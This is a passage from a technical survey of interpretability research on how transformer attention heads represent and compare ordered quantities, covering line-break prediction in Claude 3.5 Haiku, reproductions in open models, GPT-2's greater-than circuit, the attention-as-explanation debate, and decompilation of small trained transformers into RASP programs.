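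A linear regression on the residual stream also predicts the count very well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.985. This fit doesn't establish that the model stores the count along a straight line, and a straight line would be of little use for comparing the count with the width. If each had a single direction, the bilinear score could only multiply one by the other. For a given width, the product changes steadily with the count and has no peak where the two are close. A straight line would also have to be very long to keep 150 values clearly apart.

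To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's dimensions from one early layer. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly anywhere else. They then replaced the count at the end of the aluminum example with other counts, changing only the six dimensions, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

The character count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers, whose outputs affect it about four times as much as those of the MLPs. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the last newline. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the attention left on the newline depends on how many tokens have passed. The OV circuit converts this into characters at about four per token and adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Different heads cover different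 stretches of the line. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

This method can fail if the heads attend to something besides the newline. In files that record changes to code, the string "@@" marks a place where counting may have to start again. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, some heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

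### Rotating the count onto the width

Each newline token carries the length of the line it ends. Gurnee and colleagues trained a set of probes for the character count and another for the line width, with one probe direction for each value from 1 to 150. They compared the two sets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the residual stream, each count probe is most similar to the probe for the width of the same value, but the similarity never exceeds about 0.25. Passing the count probes through the query weights of a "boundary head" (the paper's term), and the width probes through its key weights, raises the best similarities to almost 1. Each count then matches a width slightly larger than itself. In a randomly chosen head of the same layer, the two sets of probes are almost unrelated.

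The head's weights thus rotate one curve onto the other with an offset, much as rotating a circle of numbers can match each number with its successor. With an offset of 5, for example, a token at character 45 best matches a newline of width 50, and a token at character 75 best matches a newline of width 80. A single pair of weight matrices can therefore detect the end of a line at any width in the range.

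A boundary head uses its scores to measure, rather than to choose between numbers as a sorting head does. The earlier lines in a text all have roughly the same width, so there is little to choose between. The match between the newline's key and the current query changes along the line, which changes how much attention the newline takes from all the other tokens. The OV circuit then writes an output that depends on the newline's share of attention.

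A single head can't determine how many characters remain in the line. If its attention to the newline peaks when 11 characters remain, it responds the same way to 5 and 17, since both are 6 away from the peak. A second head that peaks at 5 can distinguish them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has several sets of about three boundary heads, and the heads within each set have different offsets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, one head's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain.

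Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs forms a curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance. Removing these dimensions again affected the loss mainly before newlines. Replacing the number of remaining characters in the aluminum example changed the prediction.

These interventions show that the model uses the number of remaining characters. The evidence that the attention scores compute this number comes from the probes and the weights. Cosine similarity leaves out vector length, which also affects the scores, so the similarity table alone doesn't determine how much attention the newline gets. But the table agrees with the heads' attention on actual text, where each head's attention to the newline peaks at a different distance from the end of the line. Anthropic hasn't released the model's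 weights, so outside researchers can't repeat this part of the analysis.

### Whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads estimate how much room is left on the line. To predict a line break, the model also has to compare that room with the length of the next word, and this second comparison doesn't take place in attention scores.

Near the end of the model, Gurnee and colleagues found the number of remaining characters and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. This arrangement lets a single flat boundary divide cases where the next word fits from cases where it doesn't. In the aluminum example, a component that subtracts the 8 remaining characters from the 10 needed gets 2, and a positive result means the word is too long. On real text, a boundary of this kind separated line breaks from other tokens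 with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

The subtraction doesn't require multiplying the two quantities, so the model can add them up in the residual stream and leave the decision to a later layer. But detecting that two quantities are close does need a product, which a query-key circuit provides.

### Line breaks in open models

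Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in seven models with public weights. Their report, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, is an unrefereed web publication from the company T-Tech. They wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters and trained a linear probe in each layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | R² of that probe | Variance in the first three dimensions |
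|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In the better models, the counts lie in order along a smooth curve, as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, the best layer in all seven models comes after the first two layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the count. The curve is also flatter, with three dimensions capturing about as much variance in most of these models as six do in Claude.

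The two studies used different texts, which may explain part of the disagreement. Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths, while Sinii and Balagansky used only one. The web version of the T-Tech report also reports how fast the points turn in the first two dimensions. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, a full turn takes about 155 characters, close to the line length of 150. Results from a single line length can't show whether the curve would stretch or shrink to fit the text.

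Size doesn't explain which models can predict line breaks. The GPT-2 models, including GPT-2 XL, got between 12% and 20% right, while the much smaller Pythia 410M got 64%. Sinii and Balagansky think the difference comes from the training data.

Their study supports the claim that other models represent the count on a curve. It doesn't examine boundary heads or query-key weights, so it leaves open whether those models compare the count with the line width in the same way. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), a page published a month earlier, introduces a result contrary to Anthropic's but ends before stating it. The page appears to be a draft from the same account, so it doesn't qualify as a second reproduction.

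Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer on synthetic text with a fixed line width and tracked how the curve formed. The curve appeared fairly suddenly, at about the same time as the model began breaking lines accurately. As the curve appeared, the attention weights changed in only a few directions. Removing the count's dimensions made no difference early in training, but did more and more harm as the curve took shape. Because the line width was fixed, though, the model only had to learn at which count to break the line and did not need to compare the count with a variable width.

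### Other quantities that come in order

In the ICML workshop paper *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether the findings extend to other ordered quantities. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B on four tasks: how deeply a bracket is nested, how far a line of Python is indented, a cell's position in a table, and a number's magnitude. They defined magnitude as the number of digits minus one, so 250 and 900 have the same magnitude.

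As in the line-breaking study, they averaged the residual vectors for each value. They then multiplied the averages by each head's query weights and calculated two measures. The twist score is one minus the correlation between the distances among the averages before and after this step, so it is high if the head rearranges them. The ordinality score is the rank correlation between the true values and the first principal component after this step, ignoring the sign. (The first principal component is the direction in which the points vary most.)

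| Quantity | Highest twist in the two Gemma models | Highest twist in Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.03 and 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 0.21 and 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 0.22 and 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Number magnitude | 0.21 and 0.29 | 0.72 |

In Qwen, some heads strongly rearrange both indentation and magnitude. These heads keep indentation values in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77, but the correlation for magnitude is at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar conclude that the heads build an ordered curve for indentation but rearrange magnitude without any clear structure.

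These correlations are weaker evidence about attention scores than they may seem, because Bassi and Tomar used only the query weights. Both of their measures can change while every score stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues could show how two quantities match because they passed one through the query weights and the other through the key weights.

A high correlation can also arise by chance when there are few values. Indentation has only six levels, and six values in random order have a rank correlation of at least 0.77 in absolute value about 10% of the time. Several heads with high correlations are more convincing than one, but all heads in a layer start from the same six averages, so they aren't independent tests. A low correlation doesn't rule out order either. If a head arranged the magnitudes in order around a circle, the first component could rise and then fall, and the correlation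 could be close to zero.

For bracket depth, more than 90% of the variance lies in one dimension, which Bassi and Tomar interpret as a one-dimensional curve. But a single outlier can produce a dominant dimension without much order among the other values. In the layer of Gemma 2 2B that they plot, depth 0 stands apart, while depths 2 to 10 have nearly identical directions.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three main directions of each quantity with those from a token with a different value. For indentation in Qwen, a probe's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%, while replacing three random directions had no effect. This confirms that the information is concentrated in those directions, but they point out that it doesn't show whether the model's own predictions depend on them.

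Their results do suggest that a model has no single scale for all ordered sequences. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a pretrained language model. Sequences such as months and size adjectives each form an ordered line, most clearly for size adjectives, but each sequence has its own subspace. A query-key circuit that compares one kind of quantity would therefore not automatically work for another.

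### "Greater than" in GPT-2

In an early study of written numbers, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with two digits above 32. Over 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of valid end years exceeded that of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points on average.

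To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01 and fed the result to one component at a time, while the rest of the model received the original text. A component that depends on the start year then favours years that are too early. They identified a handful of attention heads in the middle and later layers and the MLPs in the last four layers.

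The heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year's last two digits and raise the score of those digits. For the start year 1732, that is "32", which isn't a valid answer. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the scores of all years above 32. The model kept 89.5% of its performance when only these heads and MLPs, along the connections Hanna and colleagues had identified, received the original year and everything else received 01. When the two inputs were swapped, the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones.

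So the attention heads fetch the number and the MLPs do the comparing. The task leaves little alternative, because a query-key circuit can only compare tokens that are in the text, and the possible end years, 33 to 99, aren't there yet. The query token at the end of the sentence is "17", the century, which doesn't determine which end years are valid.

Later work on the same task is consistent with this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the heads as attending to the start year regardless of its value. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the query-key matrices of three heads into singular vectors and finds directions that single out one of the numbers in the sentence. Such a direction distinguishes the token by its role in the sentence, which doesn't require ranking the numbers by size.

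Strong attention to the start year doesn't prove that a head contributes to the answer either. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) uses this attention only to select candidate heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three open models that complete the sentence correctly 99.6% of the time.

Successor heads, another early finding, involve numerical order in their output rather than in their query-key circuits. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads in many language models that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and do the same for numbers and months. They traced this to features that depend on a number's remainder after division by 10, so 7, 17 and 27 share a feature.

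A head that rotates numbers on a circle finds a successor that is already in the text, while a successor head can produce one that isn't. Once the successor head attends to "Monday", the step to "Tuesday" depends only on that token, so the OV circuit and any later layers that process its output carry out the step. A table of the successor head's attention scores could therefore look completely unordered.

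### Two numbers in the text

An attention score could compare two numbers if both are in the text. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study from the ACL conference's student workshop, tested six models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Each question was paired with one that swapped the two numbers, so that one answer was "Yes" and the other "No".

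They used activation patching, which copies a component's output from a run with the first question into a run with the second. The two runs differ in how strongly the model favours the right answer over the wrong one, and the effect in the table below is the share of that difference that the most important head restores.

| Model | Accuracy | Most important head | Effect | Next best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
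| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.8% | layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8% | layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.7% | layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% | layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 98.1% | layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 99.8% | layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, the output of the most important head clearly separates "Yes" questions from "No" questions, while the main directions of the residual stream entering that layer don't. In Llama and Gemma, the two groups are already separate some layers earlier. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads create the "greater than" signal in Qwen, while in Llama and Gemma it builds up earlier and across more components.

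The contrast is clearer for Gemma than for Llama. Llama's best head has more than twice the effect of its second-best head, so it stands out at least as much as the best head in Qwen2.5 7B. The claim that Llama works differently therefore rests mainly on the separation in earlier layers.

Bhardia and colleagues also pushed the heads' outputs along the direction that separates the two groups. The model's preference for "Yes" or "No" shifted roughly in proportion, and often the answer changed. The heads therefore influence the answer, but this doesn't establish that they make the comparison. There are three possibilities:

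- The head attends more to one number because it is larger, and the comparison happens in its scores.
- The head copies number information to the end of the question, and the comparison takes place in its OV circuit combined with later layers.
- An earlier layer has already compared the numbers at another position, and the head passes on the result.

Patching a head's whole output can't distinguish these cases, because the output depends on both the attention pattern and the values. Examining the main directions of the residual stream at the end of the question can't rule out the last case either, because the head may read the result from the second number's position.

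Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced the whole process in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompts had the form "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", preceded by a solved example. They found these steps:

1. At the first number, the residual stream holds the number's size along one direction.
2. At the second number, head 14 in layer 14 attends to the first one, whatever its value, and copies its size to a new direction.
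3. The residual stream adds this to the size of the second number. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so together they form a plane in which every pair of numbers has its own point.
4. Neurons in the layer-14 MLP compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the layer-15 MLP combine the results into a signal for which number is larger.

Six neurons in each of these two layers do most of the comparing. When Hindupur and colleagues held the output of these twelve neurons fixed, changing a pair's position in the plane had much less effect on the answer. After layer 15, the model represents the larger number by its position in the text rather than its value. Copying activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 therefore makes the model answer 3, because the copied activations encode that the first number is larger. The model uses a similar method for three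 numbers.

This points to the last of the three possibilities for Qwen. Bhardia and colleagues found their most important head for the 7B model in layer 18, three layers after the comparison that Hindupur and colleagues describe, so the head may only carry the result to the end of the question. This inference combines two studies that used different prompts and apparently different versions of the model. A test would be to give the head the attention pattern from one question and the values from another. If the answer follows the values, the head's scores don't make the comparison.

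Hindupur and colleagues tested only pairs of numbers with different tens digits. Qwen splits numbers into digits, so the tens digits alone are enough to determine which number in each pair is larger. It is less clear whether the same neurons also compare numbers that share a tens digit, such as 47 and 42.

Qwen also represents numbers on a curve, but it compares them using only a straight direction. This is compatible with the line-breaking study because the two tasks need different operations. Detecting that a count is close to a width requires a score that peaks, which takes a curve and a product. Finding the larger of two numbers requires only the sign of $y_1 - y_2$. An attention head adds the first number to the residual stream, and an MLP can read off the difference. Attention scores are poorly suited to this because softmax cancels the query's own term in a score of $k - q$. This would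 explain why line breaking uses the query-key circuit for proximity, while GPT-2 and Qwen both compute "greater than" in their MLPs.

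## When can such a reading be trusted, and what does it miss?

A heat map of a QK matrix can show an order that the head doesn't apply to real inputs, and an order that the head does apply may have no effect on the model's answers. Careful algebra prevents many mistakes about which keys a head scores highly, but only experiments on the running model can show whether those scores affect its answers.

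### Only the product of the query and key weights has meaning

A head's query and key weights can change together without changing any score. Take any invertible matrix $S$ with as many rows and columns as the head has dimensions, and replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q S$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (S^{-1})^T$. The new product is

$$W_Q S\,\big(W_K (S^{-1})^T\big)^T = W_Q\, S S^{-1}\, W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T$$

The same holds for heads with biases if the biases change in the same way, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows.

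Suppose a head of dimension 2 has the query vector (1, 0), and the key vector for the number $k$ is $(k, z)$, where $z$ is an unrelated property that equals 1 or −1. One possible change turns the query into (1, 10) and each key into $(k - 10z,\, z)$:

| Key | Original key vector | Changed key vector | Score in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 1) | (−7, 1) | 3 |
| 7 | (7, −1) | (17, −1) | 7 |
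| 8 | (8, 1) | (−2, 1) | 8 |
| 20 | (20, −1) | (30, −1) | 20 |

The two versions of the head behave identically, but the first entry of the key vector rises with the number only in the original version. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes that a measurement on the query or key matrix alone describes the particular choice of weights rather than what the head computes. Bassi and Tomar's measures had this problem because they used only the query weights.

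*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $D^2$ free directions of this kind in a head of dimension $D$. In GPT-2 small, that is 4,096 of a head's 98,304 query and key parameters, or about 4%, which is enough to stretch and shear the key vectors in any way. According to *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026), predictions don't change along these directions, so every version fits the training data equally well. Weight decay penalises large weights, but rotating all queries and keys in the same way doesn't change the weights' overall size. Two training runs can therefore produce the same scores from very different key weights.

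*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that two attention layers that compute the same function have the same query-key products, under conditions that include full rank and distinct heads. Their weights then differ only by changes like the one above.

Rotary embeddings leave less freedom, because $S$ must commute with the rotation. If every pair of dimensions rotates at its own speed, $S$ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. A head of dimension 128 then has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. Within a pair, the query vector's length is still meaningful only when multiplied by the key's length. In models where several query heads share one key head, the same $S$ must also work for all of them.

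### When the table differs from the real scores

Layer normalisation can change how a head ranks its keys, even when the embeddings' standard deviations differ only slightly. For example, a head might give each number $k$ a score of $k$ before normalisation. If the embedding of 60 has a standard deviation 10% larger than that of 55, dividing by 1.1 and 1 lowers the score of 60 to 54.5 and leaves 55 at 55, so the head prefers the smaller number. The same 10% difference would not reorder numbers far apart, such as 10 and 60.

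In later layers the standard deviation also depends on the context, so we can't simply correct the table for each token. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the whole operation with a linear one and check whether the model still gives the same answers:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\approx\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned gain and bias. The constant $\gamma'$ replaces both the gain and the varying standard deviation. If the answers change, no fixed table describes the head's scores exactly.

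A table of only numbers also leaves out the other tokens that compete for attention. Suppose the token 7 scores 5, the token 8 scores 4, and a special token at the start of the text scores 12. The 7 ranks above the 8, but the two together get only about 0.1% of the head's attention. The table should therefore include columns for separators and start tokens, and one should compute the attention pattern on some real inputs before calling a ranking important.

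Some pairs of tokens never occur together in training. Their entries still aren't random, because all entries come from the same few directions, so training on common pairs changes the rest too. A smooth pattern can therefore extend to pairs that were never tested in training. Other pairs occur together often, but their exact scores matter little. In a sorting model, the query 10 and the key 150 may appear together in many lists, but 150 only has to score lower than the nearer numbers. So besides weighting entries by how often their pairs occur, it helps to count how often the key comes close to having the highest score.

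When the axes are in numerical order, any smooth pattern looks meaningful. The usual check is to shuffle the labels, but this can be too easy to pass. If neighbouring numbers have similar embeddings, even a random query-key product gives them similar scores, and the plot looks smooth. A stricter check keeps the real embeddings and replaces $W_Q W_K^T$ with random matrices that have the same singular values. If these often produce an equally strong ordering, the order comes from the embeddings, not the head. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison by passing their probes through a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

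### Does high attention mean that a token matters?

A head can attend strongly to a token that has no effect on the answer. The token's OV output may be close to zero, or later layers may not use it. Researchers argued about this in 2019, mainly over recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries information from one word to the next, and the attention layer weighted the resulting vectors.

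Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it should change the prediction. Their tests did not reliably show either. The average rank correlation between attention and the prediction's sensitivity to each word was only about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They also searched for very different attention patterns that left the prediction the same. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but moving the attention to words such as "was" gave the same prediction.

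The correlations were much higher, around 0.65 on both datasets, when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector, so attention to a word's position isn't attention to that word alone. Later layers of a transformer have the same problem.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), their reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but not the conclusion drawn from the alternative attention patterns. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights directly, separately for each text, without finding a trained model that would produce them. An average film review has 179 tokens, so many different weightings can produce the same single output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second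 explanation doesn't make the original one wrong.

They then tested whether the classifiers needed attention. Training with equal attention on every word lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of diabetes patients. They dropped the two news datasets, since attention can't explain much where the model does about as well without it. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. On the diabetes records, it varied so much for one of the two classes that Jain and Wallace's alternative patterns looked less remarkable.

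In another test, they gave fixed attention patterns to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. The alternative patterns here came from a model that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the attention | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
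| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention helped the simple model on all four datasets, so it contains information about which words matter. The alternative attention did much worse on three of them but equally well on the anaemia records.

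*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that to find out which input words mattered, people should use saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu looked only at tasks where attention agrees with other importance measures. They concluded from experiments with people that even there, attention doesn't work as an explanation that increases trust in a model. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, and another survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), expects the debate to continue for some time.

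A QK matrix shows which tokens a head scores highly, and this reading can be correct even if the model's answer doesn't depend on the head. An intervention is needed to find out whether it does. One option is to make the head attend equally to all tokens in the trained model, which tests whether the model relies on the head's scores. This adapts a test by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained their classifier with equal attention from the start to test whether the task requires attention.

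### Tests on the running model

Five tests cover most of these problems:

1. Replace the learned scores with idealised ones. For an order signal, give each key a score proportional to its value, with the measured slope. For a next-larger pattern, use a smooth curve over the difference between key and query. If the model's answers stay the same, it doesn't need the irregularities that the idealised table leaves out.
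2. Remove one component at a time, by replacing its output with zero, an average or a learned constant. If nothing changes, remove it together with similar components, because another head may have taken over its work.
3. Shuffle the labels, or use random query-key products with the real embeddings, to find out how much order would appear by chance.
4. Try inputs with extreme gaps, such as runs of consecutive numbers or a list with one very large jump.
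5. Repeat the analysis on models trained from other random seeds.

The replacement test is the most direct, because removing a head shows only that the head matters, not why. The test should compare the altered model's outputs with the original's, including its mistakes, because a perfect sorting rule would get high accuracy even if the original model worked differently and made errors the rule doesn't. Testing a rival idealisation also helps, such as equal scores for all larger keys in a sorting model. The accuracy proofs of Gross and colleagues are a stricter version of this test, since they use worst-case values for everything left unexplained.

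Extreme gaps matter because average accuracy hides rare failures. The single-stage sorters of Gatmiry and colleagues sorted random lists perfectly, but many failed on runs of consecutive numbers. These sorters also learned two different solutions from the same training data, so testing one seed isn't enough.

### Rewriting a trained model as a program

Huang and colleagues have carried out the most systematic test of this kind so far. In a method they call decompilation, they turn a small trained transformer into a readable program and then check that the program behaves like the model. The program is written in their variant of RASP, where each "select" operation is a table of attention scores and other operations stand for the MLPs and the output scores.

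The method has three steps:

1. **Translation.** Every route that information can take through the model becomes a separate variable. If layer normalisation is exactly linear, the program provably gives the same outputs as the model. It can be enormous, though. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, a one-layer model with four heads became 56 lines, and a four-layer model became 16,201,616.
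2. **Pruning.** Each connection gets an adjustable gate. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original, and a learned constant replaces whatever a closed gate blocks. Both of the letter-counting programs shrank to the same three lines. Huang and colleagues prune in stages, so they never have to write out the full program.
3. **Simplification.** The method tries to swap each remaining table for one from a small library, such as "key equals query", "key equals query minus one" or a steady ranking of all keys. It accepts a swap if agreement with the model stays at 95% or more of its level after pruning. Further training pushes the other tables towards zeros and whole numbers.

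Decompilation counts as successful if the program and the model agree on at least 90% of inputs. To agree on an input, they have to match at every output position that counts in training, so one different number in a sorted list makes the whole list a mismatch. The models trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but the comparison includes inputs of up to 150.

Pruning can also distinguish an order signal from a score that depends on the query. It tests whether one score per key is enough, as it is for an order signal, or whether a table of query-key pairs is necessary.

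For sorting, Huang and colleagues used lists of distinct numbers from a vocabulary of 150 and a model with one layer and one head. Pruning removed all three score tables that involve position and left only the token-token table, which again shows the next-larger pattern. The head gathers several larger numbers, with the most weight on the smallest of them, and the MLP picks the one with the most weight. When no larger number remains, the attention spreads out, and the MLP turns this pattern into the token that ends the list. The model therefore uses a row of nearly equal scores to decide when to stop, although such a row might look like missing structure in the heat map.

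The sorting program agreed with the model on 95% of lists after pruning and 90% after simplification. The library has no next-larger pattern, so no library table replaced the learned scores. The evidence for this pattern comes only from a person's reading of the pruned table. The published heat map shows the table after the extra training, so it isn't exactly the original QK matrix. The original model sorted 97.8% of lists at the training lengths and 100% of longer ones, probably because short lists have wider gaps.

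A counting task gives a clearer test of an order signal. The model receives a first and a last number, such as 12 and 16, and writes every number from the first to the last. In a one-layer model, each number attends to the larger number in the prompt, which the model uses to determine when to stop. One head does this partly through a single score per key that gives larger numbers more weight. The step from 12 to 13 needs no attention, because a table maps the current token directly to the next output.

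In a two-layer counting model, the separator attends to the smaller of the two numbers to find the starting point. A simple ranking from the library, with the smallest number first, replaced the separator's learned scores, a direct example of an idealised order signal working inside a trained model. But after all the swaps, the program's agreement with the model had fallen from 94% to 86%, below the 90% required for success. It is unclear how much of this drop the ranking caused. Across all the decompiled models, agreement averaged 95% both before and after the swaps.

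### Which models Huang and colleagues could decompile

Huang and colleagues tested models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a fixed rule, such as correctly nested brackets. On eight of the algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised to longer inputs and could be decompiled into a program. No model generalised on addition, parity (whether the number of ones is even) or copying strings with many repeats, and decompilation failed on all three. Among the formal languages, 14 models generalised, and nine of these could be decompiled. None of the three models that failed to generalise could be.

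For the eight successful algorithmic tasks, they also trained ten models each from different random seeds. Here "generalised" means more than 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens:

| Task | Models that generalised | Models decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| More common of two bits | 10 | 10 |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 |
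| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of neighbours | 10 | 7 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 |

Sorting was among the most consistent tasks. All ten models had the same structure after pruning, and the corresponding tables had an average correlation of 0.96. The next-larger pattern therefore recurs across training runs in this set-up.

The table also weakens the claim that decompilation fails on models that don't generalise. The relationship is strong, but decompilation produced a program for at least three models that didn't generalise and produced none for at least three that did.

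Part of the relationship comes from the test, because a program has to match a failing model's erratic answers on long inputs, which a short program can hardly do. To check this, Huang and colleagues compared programs and models only on short inputs, using six models that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on long inputs. Programs could then match three of the six models, but still not the other three. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a readable mechanism, even on the inputs where the model succeeds.

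The linear version of layer normalisation caused most of the failures among models that generalised. In five of the formal languages, the model needed the varying standard deviation, which no constant could replace. A program may exist for these models that this method can't express. The method can also improve the fit by learning new constants and retraining parts of the MLPs. So good agreement shows that the program can reproduce the behaviour, but the original weights may compute some of it differently.

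Even in the successful programs, library tables replaced only 34% of the select operations, and people had to interpret the rest. The method also applies only to small GPT-2-style models with learned position embeddings. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program because its training data are so varied, but they think individual abilities might.
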